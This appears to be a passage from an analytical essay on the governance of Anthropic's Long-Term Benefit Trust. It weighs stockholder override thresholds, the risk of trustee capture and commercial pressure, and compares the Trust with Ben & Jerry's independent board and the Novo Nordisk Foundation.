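Protecting the Trust makes it possible to reverse a bad policy change later. Trustees who cannot easily be removed can choose better directors over several years, and those directors can restore a rule. This assumes that the trustees want the stricter rule. If they came to prefer looser rules, making the Trust permanent would protect people who had helped weaken the policy.

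Anthropic could protect the policy by putting it in the charter, but then every revised definition would need a stockholder vote, which would be absurd. A few procedural rules in the charter would be enough. They could require Anthropic to publish a policy on catastrophic risks, give the trustees 30 days to study any amendment, and publish their opinion before the board votes. The board could still correct its thresholds as often as it liked, but the board alone could no longer remove the duty to consult the Trust. Four directors and the founders might be able to repeal these rules, but only through a public charter amendment that they would have to explain.

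### Why let anyone override the trustees?

Anthropic argues that an override is needed because the Trust is a new kind of institution and will probably have design faults. The trustees might refuse to correct a fault that increases their own power, and without an override the company could not correct it either.

Trustees choose their own successors, which makes this worse. Morley and colleagues compare them to the directors of a hospital, who also appoint new members themselves. But when a hospital is a charity, a state attorney general can sue its directors for misusing its assets. The Trust has no known public supervisor of this kind.

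People who choose their own successors may pick colleagues they know, or people who get on well with management, and so can drift away from the original aim without anyone behaving badly. Mowshowitz writes that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If that is a fault, an override could in principle correct it, for example by reserving two places for people with technical expertise.

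Deliberate capture is a more serious danger. With five trustees, a government or a rival company would need to win over only three people to influence the choice of most directors at a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The founders' three directors and the nominating committee's say over the seventh would limit the damage but could not remove the trustees, as an override could.

### Why an override is dangerous

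Nobody is likely to organise an override vote over a small design fault, because the founders and employees would have to risk a public quarrel. They would be more likely to take that risk over a decision that threatened to cost the company a great deal of money.

If Anthropic's board held back a major model for six months because of a safety concern, the delay could be costly because the company would still be paying for its computers. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. The amount due within 12 months is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate of $16.96 billion a quarter. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts and owes some of the money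 whether or not it uses the computers.

It could afford to do so for a while, because it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. But in the meantime, founders and employees would watch rivals take its customers.

A dispute of this kind could easily concern the scaling policy. Mowshowitz interprets the registration statement to mean that Anthropic's business plan is built around AI that improves AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Trustees who opposed raising the policy's threshold for AI research would be obstructing something the company considers essential to its survival.

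The trustees can make mistakes, but letting stockholders override them would not necessarily improve decisions. If the trustees were right in seven of ten serious disputes over costly delays, stockholders who overruled them every time would correct three mistakes and make seven new ones. An override is useful only if stockholders are much more likely to use it when the trustees are wrong than when they are right.

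Outside investors would probably fail this test, because a delay costs them the same whether or not it is justified. Employees might do better despite their own conflicts of interest, because many know the models well and could tell a real safety problem from an excuse.

### Did rising thresholds solve the problem?

Anthropic hoped to reconcile these two concerns by raising the required supermajority over time. This is sensible, since it makes the Trust easy to fix early on and harder to dismantle as it matures.

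The problem is that the schedule followed fundraising and the calendar rather than experience of how the Trust works. When the higher thresholds took effect in November 2025, the trustees had chosen two directors but had not publicly opposed the board or removed anyone from it. Anthropic had learned something about how slowly they made appointments but almost nothing about how they would behave in a dispute. This experience could also go out of date, because the trustees and the problems they face change. Only one of the first five trustees was still serving a year later.

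Higher thresholds also make overrides harder whether or not they are justified. If a hostile government had captured the Trust, an 85% vote to remove the captured trustees would have been as hard to organise as one to punish honest trustees. A supermajority shows that many people are unhappy with the Trust, but that could be because it is failing or because it is doing its job.

The schedule also ended about a year after the increase, when Anthropic replaced the classes of stock that the thresholds depended on. Whether Anthropic has kept its promise of growing protection now depends on the size of the Class E vote, which is unknown.

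A delay would distinguish between the two kinds of override better than a high threshold. Sweden changes its constitution only if its parliament passes the same amendment twice, with a general election in between. Anthropic could similarly require founders and employees to vote twice, a year apart. A fault in the Trust's design would remain at the second vote, whereas most quarrels over a particular model would have ended. But a captured Trust could do a lot of harm in a year, so the company would need a faster remedy for proven misconduct, such as asking a court to suspend a trustee.

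### Who is protected from whom

The arrangement protects the Trust and the founders from outside investors. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which summarizes a CNBC report, the prospectus warns that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders, and that the structure could make it harder to carry out an unwanted merger or remove directors through a stockholder vote.

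"Amoral drift", which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), is a good reason to keep investors from deciding the Trust's fate. A company that gives up some profit for ethical reasons is worth more to a buyer without those scruples, who can offer a higher price. Each small stockholder may dislike the buyer but sells anyway, because one refusal won't stop the sale. The same reasoning applies to voting on an override. An investor with a thousand shares gains from a faster release and can reasonably think that one vote won't cause a catastrophe.

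Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, gave a similar example to the Associated Press, in a story carried by Boston 25 News. In his view, even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run the platform, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so high. A public benefit corporation's directors could have considered more than the price. At Anthropic, a hostile buyer would also have to overcome the founders' votes and the directors the Trust elects.

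Amazon and Google have no general vote, but each owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion and has a contract of about the same value to sell it computing. They could use these ties to press the company to keep growing, even without a board seat.

The founders are the best protected group, since they can outvote the investors and veto any override of the Trust. In an earlier version of the registration statement that Reuters obtained, Anthropic called them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times. They have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their financial motive for rushing a model. But people can want to beat their rivals because they believe the world will be safer if they win, and the pledge doesn't weaken that motive.

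The trustees and the employees are the main internal checks on the founders. The trustees have the more regular power because they choose directors. The employees can only refuse to help the founders override the Trust; they cannot elect directors or stop a change to the scaling policy.

The public has no vote at any stage and relies on the trustees to act for it. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman, argued in an Economist article quoted by TIME that self-regulation without outside oversight "will end up unenforceable", especially under pressure from enormous profits. Their argument is hard to rebut for the scaling policy because nobody outside Anthropic can compel the company to keep it.

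### What scholars have concluded

In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon found that the purposes of listed public benefit corporations were too vague to have much legal effect. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its purpose has the same weakness. One director could call releasing a model "responsible" because it helps scientists, another could say the same of withholding it, and a court would have little basis for choosing between them. Making the purpose harder to remove would therefore achieve less than making the Trust harder to remove.

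*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, applies the idea of amoral drift to Anthropic and OpenAI. It argues that unusual governance structures may not withstand pressure from stakeholders whom an AI company cannot do without. This is a serious problem for Anthropic, whose best researchers and largest suppliers are very hard to replace. The Class E vote gives some of those researchers a formal say in whether to override the Trust. Whether this helps or hurts the trustees will depend on whether the staff care most about safety or about winning.

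Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, doubts that people in the industry can judge the public benefit well. She told the Associated Press that Silicon Valley has "echo chambers" whose members really think they are working for the good of humanity and might not ask the right questions. Her concern applies to founders and employees alike, so requiring the two groups to agree is a weaker safeguard than it appears.

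Other scholarship is more favourable to the design, including work by Morley and colleagues, who helped to create it, and the paper behind Fortune's "kill switch" report. Gadinis takes a middle position. He thinks the Trust can hold the company accountable only up to a point, but expects the listing to help, because investors will ask questions and the company will want to earn their trust by answering them. He thinks this incentive could be as powerful as the formal structure. The incentive might work well after a well-publicised accident or a missed safety deadline, but investors are less likely to ask about a revised definition in the scaling policy unless it affects revenue.

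The critics have the stronger argument about the company's public benefit purpose, because directors can satisfy it in almost any way they like. They are less convincing about the Trust, because electing directors is a real power that most public benefit corporations give only to investors. But the trustees might lose that power after using it against the founders.

### Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board responsible for Ben & Jerry's social mission. Most of the board's members chose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, and the merger agreement had no expiry date.

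The arrangement worked for two decades, until the board made a decision that was costly for the owner. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories, and several US states divested from Unilever in response. In 2022 Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to the local licensee, who continued the sales. The independent board sued, a judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled. In 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of silencing it over Gaza. After Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, the new owner introduced term limits that forced out the board's chair.

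Unilever got around a decision by Ben & Jerry's independent board without abolishing the board, and the next owner changed who could serve on it. Anthropic's trustees have reason to worry about both methods, since management can move rules out of the scaling policy, and a change to the unpublished Trust Agreement could alter who may be a trustee.

The Trust has a major advantage over that board because it elects directors of Anthropic itself, whereas Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's and could choose its chief executive. But the trustees lack the direct authority over the scaling policy that the Ben & Jerry's board had over the social mission. The dispute was also about politics rather than a catastrophe, so some people who want a strong Trust would have sided with Unilever.

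### Novo Nordisk

Foundations have long controlled large companies in Denmark. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk with about 77% of the votes but about 28% of the shares. In October 2025, after the company lost ground in the market for obesity drugs, the foundation wanted to replace much of the board quickly, but the directors preferred a slower change. Seven of them, including the chair, announced that they would leave, and within a month stockholders elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the company's board.

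This shows that a controlling body with enough votes and candidates ready to serve can replace directors within weeks, though Anthropic's trustees have taken much longer to fill a single seat. The foundation was trying to improve its company's commercial performance, which investors also had reason to want. Trustees who replaced directors to slow Anthropic down would meet much more resistance. The foundation could also choose a majority of the directors whom stockholders elect, while Anthropic's trustees need a committee's consent to choose a fourth director.

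Danish foundations also appear to be durable owners. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen and colleagues, found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than others. This is evidence that an owner without personal investors can run a business successfully for decades. However, such foundations usually depend on the company's dividends, whereas Anthropic's Trust receives nothing if the company does well.

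The most useful difference is who can correct the foundation. A Danish industrial foundation often chooses its own board members, but a public authority supervises it and must consent before it changes its statutes. The company's managers and other stockholders cannot vote to abolish it. Denmark can therefore protect a foundation strongly while still allowing its mistakes to be corrected.

OpenAI has a partial American equivalent. When it reorganised in 2025, its nonprofit parent had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who obtained safety commitments before agreeing not to object. No attorney general has a similar role at Anthropic, because it began as a company and not as a charity. Anthropic could let an outside body, such as a court or a panel it does not appoint, decide whether the Trust has failed before any override vote takes place. Currently, the founders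 and employees would probably make that judgment themselves, while owning shares whose price depends on it.
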